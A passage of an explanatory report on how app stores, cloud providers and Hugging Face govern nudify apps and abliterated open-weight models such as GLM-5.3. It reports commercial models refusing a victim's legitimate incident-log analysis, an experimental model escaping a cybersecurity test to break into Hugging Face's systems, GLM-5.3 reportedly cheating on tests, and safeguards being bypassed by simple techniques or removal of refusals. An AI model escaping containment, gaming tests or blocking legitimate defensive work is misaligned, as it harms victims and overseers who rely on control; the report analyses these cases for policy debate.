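The October shares look worse than January's, but the removals were counted at a different stage. In January and April the researchers counted them after sending the companies their findings. For the third report, they asked Apple for comment around October 13, two weeks after the count in the table, so the stores may have removed some of those 31 apps on their own. Google later said it had suspended violating apps and restricted related searches. But Google's figures are below Apple's in all three reports, and the gap has widened.

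The group also found that apps kept working on the test phones after the stores removed them. Apple and Google can both disable installed apps, and Google has done so with malware, but apparently neither company did this here. Disabling an app would be drastic for a general photo editor with one bad feature, but not for an app made to undress people in images.

### What the download and revenue figures mean

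The reports cite totals from AppMagic, which estimates app sales. The January apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, and the April apps had 483 million and $122 million. For October, the totals are 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

These totals include people who downloaded the apps for ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo. The average app on the January list had about 11 million downloads, compared with about 41 million on the October list. The average rose because the October search terms brought in popular general-purpose editors, not because the undressing business grew fourfold. The January total also includes apps that people mostly use for other things. One face-swapping app on that list has over 100 million Android installations, roughly a seventh of that list's downloads, and most of its users put their faces into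 film scenes and memes.

Users spent the $3.9 billion in the apps, but *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a director of the women's campaign group UltraViolet, treats it as Apple's and Google's own income. The stores' share would be at most $1.2 billion, and nobody knows how much of that came from people making fake nudes. Apple disputed the nudify label for some of the editing apps, and the October report does not give the number that could produce full nudity.

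Testers who relied mainly on free features will also have missed some unsafe apps, making their counts too low. Daffalla and colleagues, who paid for subscriptions where they had to, found that more than half of the unsafe face-swapping apps charged for the feature.

### Apps that change after review

In August, Apple removed an app for making pornographic fakes of real people, which its developer had advertised on Meta's platforms. One ad featured a woman resembling a prominent American politician (Mendes, 2026, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*).

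In early November WIRED exposed a much larger operation, a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and similar services. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's report at length. When someone opened an app, a server used information about them to decide whether to show the innocent service or a tool that made explicit pictures and videos from uploaded photos. Some of the tool's ready-made scenes depicted rape. The operators had been publishing these apps for around a year, at times dozens a week, and users could pay through Apple's and Google's payment systems.

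Apple told WIRED that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps displayed. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the operators were Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, which removed traces of its connection after journalists got in touch. Both stores took down a substantial number of the apps. Apple removed 19, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The figure of 400 includes websites and apps in Google's store, so 19 out of 400 is not Apple's removal rate.

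Apple had already announced changes to its App Review Guidelines on October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes them as a crackdown on both nudify apps and apps that change after approval. The guidelines now expressly prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and require apps to prevent and remove such images. The Japanese phone news site すまほん!! reports in *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) that a new guideline, 2.5.19, allows Apple to expel developers from the store for altering an app after review.

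Apple's announcement acknowledged that its rules had long prohibited hidden features and pornographic apps, including nudify apps. Tsai, a software developer, argued that stronger wording would therefore not help, because app review cannot defend against a developer who swaps the content later. The timing supports him, since the network was still in the store when WIRED published its findings more than two weeks after the new rules.

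The new rules do help somewhat, though. Apple charges developers $99 a year and checks who they are, so losing an Apple account is a bigger setback than losing a free Hugging Face one. A network that releases dozens of apps a week can presumably afford many accounts, but a small developer might be deterred. Because the rules now explicitly ban non-consensual imagery, Apple's staff also no longer have to argue that a face-swapping app is "creepy".

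The stores would have to check apps again after approval to catch the rest. They could reopen apps from ordinary accounts, weeks later and in different countries, and follow the advertisements that bring in users, as the journalists and researchers did. They also have information that outsiders lack, which should help them notice a language-learning app that loads its content from the same websites as a hundred others, or a workout app whose customers all arrive from one set of advertisements. Apple and Google could also afford automatic tests like the one AI Forensics built for Spaces.

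### Face-swapping apps and the limits of a purpose test

Many apps outside the hidden network don't disguise what they do, but can make sexual fakes because nobody prevented it. Daffalla and colleagues, of Cornell and Georgetown universities, measured how common this is among face-swapping apps, most of which offer to put a friend's face into a film scene or a joke photo.

Researchers collected 420 apps from the Apple and Google app stores and excluded those that didn't work, had no face-swap feature, or only let users insert a face into the developer's own pictures. That left 155 apps in which a user could supply both the face and the body. The researchers tested each app with four pairs of AI-generated images, one pair each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. Each pair had an image of a clothed person, for the face, and an image of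 a nude body. They didn't try to get around any safeguards.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four swaps worked | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Some worked | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| None worked | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Seventy percent of the apps had no effective protection. Some displayed a warning against explicit material but carried out the swap anyway. Of the 16 apps with patchy filters, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones.

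None of the 155 app store descriptions mentioned undressing or sexual fakes, so a purpose test that relied on them would have passed all 109 unsafe apps. A ban based on what an app can do would cover those apps, but it would be as sweeping as a similar ban on image models.

A better test is whether an app has a working filter. This is easier to require of a face-swap app than of an image generator, because the user has to upload a nude picture first and the app only has to detect the nudity and stop. Few people have a good reason to put a face on a naked body, so a filter would rarely get in the way of honest users. The 30 safe apps show that such filtering is feasible, and on average they were no more expensive than the unsafe ones. Daffalla and colleagues likewise recommend that platforms and lawmakers require safety filters in dual-use image editors.

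A written requirement is not enough on its own. Google required generative AI apps to block prohibited content, and the researchers suggest this may be one reason its apps did better than Apple's. But 59% of the Android apps failed completely, compared with 80% of those on Apple's store. Google had evidently not tested them, although three researchers checked 155 apps by hand with ordinary equipment.

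One of the apps with inconsistent filters is the face-swapping app with over 100 million Android installations. Its lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. The university researchers, who did not say when they tested it, found that both versions blocked three of the nude swaps but allowed the one with a dark-skinned man. A reviewer who tried only a picture of a white woman would therefore have missed the failure.

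Reviewers can still judge the worst developers by their purpose if they look beyond the store. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that many makers of face-swapping apps advertise on pornography sites and social media to people who want fake nudes, while keeping their store descriptions tame. The unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store. The app stores could take such marketing into account, as GitHub does. They should expel developers who advertise on pornography sites, but give those who forgot a filter a deadline to add one.

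### Grok

Apple and Google handled the best-known case in roughly this way. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps.

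X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok, but kept it. The Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report and left it out of the count because the iPhone and Android versions both blocked requests to undress women. In December, Sherman complained that both stores still carried Grok.

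Grok had clearly broken the stores' rules. Google's policy covers sexually suggestive images of people in minimal clothing, and the January report had counted many apps because they could make such images. Some of those apps were much smaller than Grok. One had little more than 10,000 downloads, while Grok at its peak produced more images than that in two hours. A small developer whose app Google removed within hours could reasonably feel that Musk's company got better treatment.

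But Apple also warned the developers of other apps in January, so a warning before removal was not special treatment for Grok. There were also good reasons to prefer a warning, because people use the chatbot for many other things, and removing the app would have left Grok available on the web, where anyone could have kept making the pictures. The regulators' investigations may have done more than Apple to bring about the resulting filter, but it protects people from every user of the app, including those who had already installed it.

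However, the fix did not reach every app that ran on Grok. In the April tests, a small chatbot app in Apple's store sent photos to xAI's servers and returned a picture of a woman topless. Its developer told the researchers that he was using Grok to generate images and had "no idea" it could produce such content, and he then tightened the settings. Apple could have removed his app or Grok's own, but other apps could still have used the model this way, and only xAI could have stopped them all at once.

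## Cloud providers, web hosts and their model catalogues

Like xAI, the large cloud companies let app makers use models remotely. They sell access to models from many developers through catalogues such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Model Garden. They also rent out servers on which customers can run their own software. They and more specialised firms supply websites, including those that sell fake nudes, with domain names, content delivery networks and sign-in buttons.

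### How a model gets into a catalogue

A cloud provider's model catalogue somewhat resembles a model hub, but customers usually run the models on the provider's machines and pay for the use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) adds some models to its Bedrock catalogue a few at a time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced a batch in February, all from Chinese developers. In October AWS added GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. AWS shares the revenue from the model's use with Zhipu, according to 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Chinese business news report. AWS therefore earns more when customers use a model more, whereas a hub gives most files away.

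Microsoft and Google take far more models from Hugging Face. Foundry's collection has over 11,000, and Hugging Face (2026) describes how they get there:

1. Microsoft and Hugging Face pick models that are trending or that customers have asked for.
2. They check the licence against Microsoft's distribution policy, and check the files for code that would run when someone loads the model.
3. Microsoft builds the software that will run the model and scans it for security flaws.
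4. It copies the weights from Hugging Face once and stores them on its own servers.
5. It tests speed and compatibility, then publishes the model.

The published procedure for adding a model doesn't include a check for what harm it could do. Hugging Face's conditions for requesting an addition cover file format, type of task and malware scans, but not the harm a model could do. Staff may still turn down an obviously abusive model, but the procedure doesn't require them to.

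Google Cloud adds the latest popular Hugging Face models automatically, without waiting for a request. Hugging Face and an outside scanner check the files, and Google blocks any they find unsafe, meaning that the file might attack the customer's computer. Customers can still run a model marked "suspicious", after a warning to review it first.

Choosing models by popularity incidentally keeps out a lot of harmful material. Hugging Face has over 3 million models, and Foundry offers fewer than 0.4% of them. An adapter of one woman's face on a page called "Test model" is unlikely to be popular enough to be included, but general image models do get in. Google has checked the settings for a model in the Flux family, which Civitai's users often adapted to copy real people. Allowing general models is consistent with GitHub's exemption for general-purpose tools, and there are good reasons for it,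 but preventing abuse then depends on the terms of use and whichever filters the customer switches on.

### Withdrawing a model

Google Cloud gives only one reason for removing a Hugging Face model from its gallery, which is malware, and it removes such models immediately. Microsoft's Foundry has its own copy of the weights, so deleting a model's page on Hugging Face would not by itself delete the model from Foundry. Microsoft and Hugging Face could easily fix this, because Microsoft says Hugging Face creates and maintains the collection. Access rules already carry over, since Microsoft requires customers who want a gated model to prove with a Hugging Face token that they have been granted access.

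It is hard for outsiders to tell whether any of the three companies has withdrawn an open-weight model because of the harm it did. Providers routinely drop old models from their catalogues, and Microsoft leaves retired ones off its list, so a model withdrawn for harm could disappear in the same way as an obsolete one. By contrast, GitHub publishes the copyright notices it receives, and even Hugging Face's thin index of requests shows that someone complained. Cloud providers could at least list a reason for each withdrawal so that outsiders can judge the decision.

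### Models that customers bring themselves

Withdrawing a model from a catalogue also matters less if customers can upload it themselves. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains how to do this on Bedrock. The model must belong to a supported family, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen, and be in the right file format, and text models must be under 200 gigabytes. The customer is responsible for complying with the licence. Bedrock checks during the import that the model's architecture (its basic design) is compatible, according to AWS's *Submit a model import job*.

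An abliterated model, whose refusals someone has removed, normally keeps the architecture of the original. It would therefore pass the technical checks that AWS describes. The terms of use are less clear. The Responsible AI Policy of AWS applies to third-party models as well as Amazon's own. It bans, among other things:

- depicting a person's voice or likeness without their consent, including in sexual images
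- harming or abusing minors, and harassing anyone
- deliberate disinformation
- acting "to intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality"

The last ban clearly covers a customer who tricks a model on AWS into ignoring its safeguards. It may not cover a customer who imports a model that someone else has already altered, since that customer has not bypassed any safeguards on Amazon's servers. The other bans still apply to how the customer uses the model, so a security team could run it to test its defences but a blackmailer could not use it for blackmail. The policy also forbids customers to "allow others to use" the service for these purposes, which would make an app developer responsible for what the app's users do.

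Bedrock's import feature is of little use to nudify businesses because it supports only language models, a few of which can read pictures but none of which can generate them. Google's service does run image generators from Hugging Face. For models outside the catalogue, Google Cloud offers ready-made notebooks for deploying them independently, and Huang (2025) presents a tool for putting customised Hugging Face models online with a couple of commands. In July 2026, Microsoft was still planning its equivalent for customers' own weights in Foundry.

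### What a provider sees of its customers' requests

AWS uses classifiers to automatically sort Bedrock requests and answers by type of harm, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The company looks for repeated violations in the results, but its staff do not read the requests or answers, and AWS does not keep them. Bedrock blocks images that appear to show child sexual abuse and may report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

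Hugging Face said this kind of central check was not technically possible across all its Spaces. Amazon has an easier job because every request to Bedrock goes through its own interface in a known format, but its checks show that a company can filter hosted models at a large scale without employees looking through customers' data.

Enforcement is gentler. AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or refuses to comply. An email is about right for a careless developer, like the one whose chatbot app ran on Grok, but it gives a deliberate abuser a warning and time to move elsewhere. AWS doesn't publish the number of accounts it has suspended, so outsiders can't tell how often the emails lead to suspension.

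Providers can also vet customers before giving them access to a model. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) reports that customers must enrol and get approval before they can use this OpenAI model for cybersecurity work. This works because OpenAI has not released the weights, whereas customers whom AWS rejected for an open-weight model could download the weights themselves.

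### The companies behind nudify websites

In July 2025 Indicator published a study, led by the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos, of 85 websites that sell fake nudes made from photos that customers supply. The team reviewed the sites by hand and inspected their source code to see which companies' services they used. Amazon or Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of the sites (73%). Visitors could log in with a Google account on 53 of the 85 sites (62%). Indicator was threatened with a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates over the article.

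The companies may have cut off some services after the study, but the biggest sites kept much of their support. When Indicator checked again in late 2025, five of the ten leading sites it tracked used Cloudflare and six offered Google login. Together, the ten received more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harm, made a larger survey in March 2026. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites and combines an automated scan of their technical records with a closer look at 28 of the busiest. The table lists the main services and the likely effect of losing each one.

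| Service | Main supplier and share of sites | If the supplier ends the service |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and protection from attack | Cloudflare, 104 of 181 | The site drops offline until the operator switches to a rival |
| Hosting of the web pages | Vercel, 28 of 181 | The operator has to upload the pages elsewhere |
| Domain name | Namecheap, 65 of 181 | The site loses the address its visitors know |
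| Security certificate | Google, 58% | Browsers warn visitors away until the operator gets another, often free |
| Login with an existing account | Google, 53 of the 85 sites in Indicator's study | Visitors have to register by email or another method |
| Visitor statistics | Google, 93 of 181 | The site works as before, but its owner knows less about its visitors |

ISD argues that a few policy decisions by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a disproportionate share of these sites. That is right for Cloudflare and Namecheap, but less so for Google, because sites could easily replace or do without most of its services in the table. The 58% shares for Cloudflare and for Google's certificates probably cover largely the same sites, because Cloudflare gets certificates from Google for many of its customers.

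Domain names may be the most useful place to intervene. More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's survey were direct, which suggests that people had typed the address, saved it or clicked a link in a private message. They could no longer reach the site that way if a registrar suspended its domain name. Another quarter of visits came from search engines, where a site that moves to a new address has to build up its ranking again.

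### How quickly the sites can return

ISD also explains why one-off terminations achieve little. Many sites use standard software that an operator can quickly install with a new provider, and many operators run several sites, partly in case one is taken down. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites with identical browser icons, and others that shared a support email address. It also counts ten domains at a single Vercel address as a sign of common ownership, but this is weak evidence because Vercel puts unrelated customers behind the same address. On Telegram, ISD found at least 36 bots that make fake nudes, and these bots don't need a website.

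One termination did help to close a site for good. MrDeepFakes shut down after losing a service provider and some data. Its owners could not easily replace its video archive and forum, which had been built up over years. A nudify site, by contrast, stores little of value beyond its code and its customers' credits. Indicator's late-2025 article makes a similar distinction, counting the closure as progress against the spread of fake nudes but finding them as easy to make as ever.

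Providers would have to act together, as ISD recommends, and against all of an operator's sites at once. They are better placed than researchers to identify those sites. Owners had hidden their names from the public registration records of 144 of the 181 domains, but a registrar normally has its own customers' contact and payment details, and a host can see which sites one account pays for.

Those details may not lead to the person responsible, though. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none had a simple registration in one country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites belonged to a business registered in England, partly at a home address in Norwich, and in Belize. Its terms of service were under Estonian law. One of its companies collected the money and another provided the service.

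### Which providers can plausibly say they did not know

ISD found no sign that the infrastructure companies knew what these sites did, which is believable because most of them have so many customers. But finding out would be much harder in some cases than in others.

A company that rents out plain servers knows the least about what its customers are doing. It can see how much computing a customer uses, but not which model is running or what images it produces, and hospitals and banks would not rent from it if it inspected their work. A model hub's staff can examine the uploaded file and its page, but often don't know who the uploader is. A server company that learns of abuse can end the customer's service, while a hub can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

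Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's login service have a weaker excuse because the sites they serve are public. Their staff could open the page and read the offer to undress "any woman", as ISD's researchers did. Sites must also register with Google before offering Google login, so Google has a list it could check.

Companies should not cut off every site on ISD's list, however. Besides sites made for undressing people, it includes face-swappers, clothes-changing tools and general photo editors that lacked safeguards. Its ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, roughly five times as many as Indicator's ten, and many of those visitors probably wanted ordinary edits. Delivery companies and registrars can't remove a single feature, only drop the whole site. As with app stores, the companies should immediately cut off sites that advertise undressing and give general editors a deadline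 to add a filter.

The public knows least about the machines that generate the pictures. ISD's scan read domain records, certificates and the technical information a site sends to browsers, which describe the website but not the model behind it. That model may run on servers rented from a different company, and Cloudflare's network normally hides the address of the server behind a site. Cloudflare has to know that address to fetch the pages, so when it drops a nudify site, it could also give the address to the company that owns the server, which could then investigate its customer.

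## Hugging Face and models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated, or uncensored, models, which are open-weight language models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock can find one there to import.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed, about 0.2% of everything on the hub. The count relies on tags, so it misses altered models that nobody tagged and probably includes several versions of the same model.

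These models are harder to judge than the tools discussed earlier. An adapter that reproduces a woman's face has an obvious victim and a nudify app has an obvious use, but an abliterated model can do whatever the original could, so it will help with a violent novel or a medical question as readily as with malware. The danger depends largely on how capable the original was. It was lower when open models were poor at hacking, but GLM-5.3, which AWS added to Bedrock in October, is good at it.

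### What GLM-5.3 can do

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave only selected security partners access during that time. The weights reached Hugging Face on August 28. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged in its description of the model that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected.

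On September 17, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and found the model to be the strongest open-weight model in that field. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found the previous version as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released four months before GLM-5.2.

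Anthropic published its own tests on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. It also reports how well the safeguards held. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main attack results.

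| What Anthropic tested | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Taking control of how open-source programs run, in a set of 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Getting round the model's safeguards with simple techniques | Worked 64–100% of the time | Failed against safeguarded Claude models |

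The gap between 50 and 56 successes is small enough that it could be due to chance. In a less formal test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. One session isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but the result is harder to dismiss than the benchmark scores because nobody had published those flaws for the model to learn from.

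Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a warning about a free rival also helps to sell Anthropic's restricted models. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, pointed out this financial motive and thought Anthropic was right anyway. Several testers without a rival product reached similar conclusions about the model's ability:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, about where the best closed models had been six to seven months before.
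- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on October 30 that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks that each needed several steps. It completed three of them at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes the tests.

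Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for the comparison of safeguards, because Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences best. But Irregular's results support the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Irregular used the official release, with whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it, and the model didn't refuse any of the 13 attacks.

Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Anthropic got 12%, mostly because the two scored it differently. Z.ai's score, as described in *GLM-5.3* (2026), averages how far the model got on each of 41 tasks, pooled over three revisions, while Anthropic's counts only complete exploits. On Z.ai's measure, a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, scored 78.0%, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model that worried Anthropic in the spring, but it was still behind Mythos 5.

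Some of these scores may also overstate the model's ability. In a separate Irregular test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 relied partly on code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. It would have less memorized code to draw on when searching a bank's private software. This is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but memorization doesn't account for the unknown browser flaws.

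### The removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed this model and left others up, but it did not answer. Nvidia had by then announced its purchase of Hugging Face.

The same uploader still had several other models on the site in November, including a second abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of another Chinese model. The uploader claimed that the second GLM-5.3 version refused fewer than one in ten harmful requests. Other users also offered models for hacking. One had uploaded a GLM-5.3 derivative as a tool for offensive work and said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a victim types, in tests.

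Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Like GitHub's rule on deepfake tools, the policy depends on what a model was designed for, so it can allow one model and prohibit another that may do much the same thing.

| Model | How the uploader presented it | Under the policy | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uploader's GLM-5.3 version for hacking | No refusals, for offensive use | Probably banned | Removed |
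| Same uploader's second GLM-5.3 version | Few refusals | Probably allowed | Online, after users accept conditions |
| Another user's GLM-5.3 version | For offensive use, with claims of working ransomware | Banned | Online |
| Most other abliterated models | No refusals | Allowed | Many still online |

The first case is less clear than it looks, because "offensive" security work includes legally breaking into a client's systems to find weak points before criminals do. The uploader could have argued that the model was for these testers, who have their clients' permission and so don't gain unauthorised access. A model whose makers boast that it writes ransomware is much harder to defend, since the policy expressly mentions malicious code. Hugging Face removed the first model but kept the ransomware one, which broke the rule more plainly.

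Perhaps somebody had reported only the first, which may also be why Hugging Face disabled singing models of Xi Jinping but not of Joe Biden. But the makers of the ransomware model described its purpose on a public page, so staff could have found it with a text search. Hugging Face could also act against a derivative that breaks the original model's licence, as it said it was doing with the Xi models. However, reports disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has the permissive MIT licence. KIberblick says it does not, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it does.

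The first uploader's two versions of GLM-5.3 started from the same weights, and the uploader had removed refusals from both. The version that Hugging Face took down may also have had extra training in hacking, which would make it more dangerous as well as more openly aimed at attacks. If it had none, the two versions differed mainly in their descriptions, and an attacker could switch to the other without losing anything. Hugging Face has not published anything that shows whether the removed version had this training.

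Users have to accept conditions before downloading the surviving version, but the uploader sets those conditions, so they are unlikely to stop anyone planning a crime.

Nobody has publicly established whether copies of the removed file exist elsewhere. Anyone who kept one has less reason to upload it again than Civitai's users had after the ban there, because Hugging Face still hosts similar models.

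### Public downloads and private changes

Critics of hosting these models accept that a skilled person can remove the safeguards at home. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal doing this is different from a site distributing the result to everyone. He called the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but a teenager or small-time fraudster might not be able to, and would also need to know how to do the work. A free download saves them both the money and the learning. Most of Civitai's users downloaded finished models instead of making their own, which supports the critics' argument.

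Running a model privately also removes the chance that its developer will notice an attack and suspend the account. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects criminals to use private models as teams of hackers that break into a network, stay there and spread with only occasional human supervision. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, likewise warned of near-frontier capability without guardrails, though his company sells protection against such attacks, so he stands to gain from the alarm.

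For GLM-5.3, though, the critics' argument is weaker than it first appears. The model has 320 billion parameters and, according to KIberblick, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Someone who can buy or rent such a machine can probably find another $1,200. Z.ai has since released a smaller and cheaper version, which will weaken this reply to the critics.

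The official GLM-5.3 release's safeguards are also weak, and it accepted all 13 of Irregular's attacks. If simple techniques get round those safeguards most of the time, the abliterated copy saves an attacker less trouble than its description suggests. It still saves some, since Stokel-Walker reports that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests once the researchers had removed its safeguards. But Hugging Face also hosts the official release, so deleting the abliterated copies leaves most of the danger on the site.

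Removing abliterated versions ought to matter more for models whose original refusals are firmer, because an altered copy gives an unskilled user answers that the original would have withheld. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into harmful answers than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that this measured only resistance to cleverly worded prompts, and that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are.

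There is also disagreement about how much attackers need these skills. Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, an article on the earlier Mythos model, argues that a shortage of new exploits does not hold most attackers back, because stolen passwords and known flaws already work well enough. His two articles are compatible, since an AI model could help a criminal more by doing the routine work of twenty attacks than by finding one new flaw. If so, the exploit tests measure only part of the danger, and some less capable abliterated models deserve attention too.

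On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but the period is short, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved when AI agents broke into its systems that summer.

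### The July intrusion and the defenders' case

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to get into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was a system of AI agents that stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces.

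The staff wanted AI to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through their makers' paid services. The analysis meant sending in large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

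OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the intrusion began inside OpenAI, when an experimental model escaped from a cybersecurity test. The model that did the damage was closed and under its developer's control, and an open model helped with the cleanup. Hugging Face learned the source of the attack only when OpenAI published it, five days after the disclosure.

The best argument for open weights in the security debate is that a company under attack may not have time to persuade a provider that it is the victim, and that sending its secrets to an outside service may be unwise or unlawful. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's blog, concluded that companies should have their own open model ready in advance. Hugging Face profits from the popularity of open models, as Anthropic profits from closed ones, but the account of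 the blocked requests is specific and plausible.

The incident is a weaker argument for hosting abliterated models. Hugging Face used the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had published and mentions no altered copy. That official model read the log with its refusals intact. The company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident therefore shows that defenders benefit from a capable model they can run themselves, but not whether they need one that never refuses.

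Some people probably have legitimate reasons to use models with their safeguards removed. A tester hired to attack a company's network may need a working exploit, and a model that refuses partway through is of little use. Researchers who study how refusals work need altered models for comparison. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine", and many people must want that for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or getting frank medical advice. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research provided the scientific basis for abliteration, said that he felt "a bit torn".

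Closed companies answer the testers differently, by giving vetted organisations a less restricted model. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to such organisations. So Anthropic agrees with the uploaders on Hugging Face that defenders sometimes need a model without these refusals, but disagrees about who should have it. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

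Vetting suits large organisations that apply ahead of time, but a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday is unlikely to be vetted quickly enough. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops technology for controlling access to data and models, proposes that a provider could make a narrow exception for a user who can prove where the logs came from and why they need analysing. That might have helped Hugging Face, but its staff would still have had to send the attacker's data to somebody else.

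Vetting also gives defenders only a limited head start. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. A column in Lawfare concluded that keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Better security would help more than deleting copies, but it takes years, and even an extra month gives defenders time to fix some flaws.

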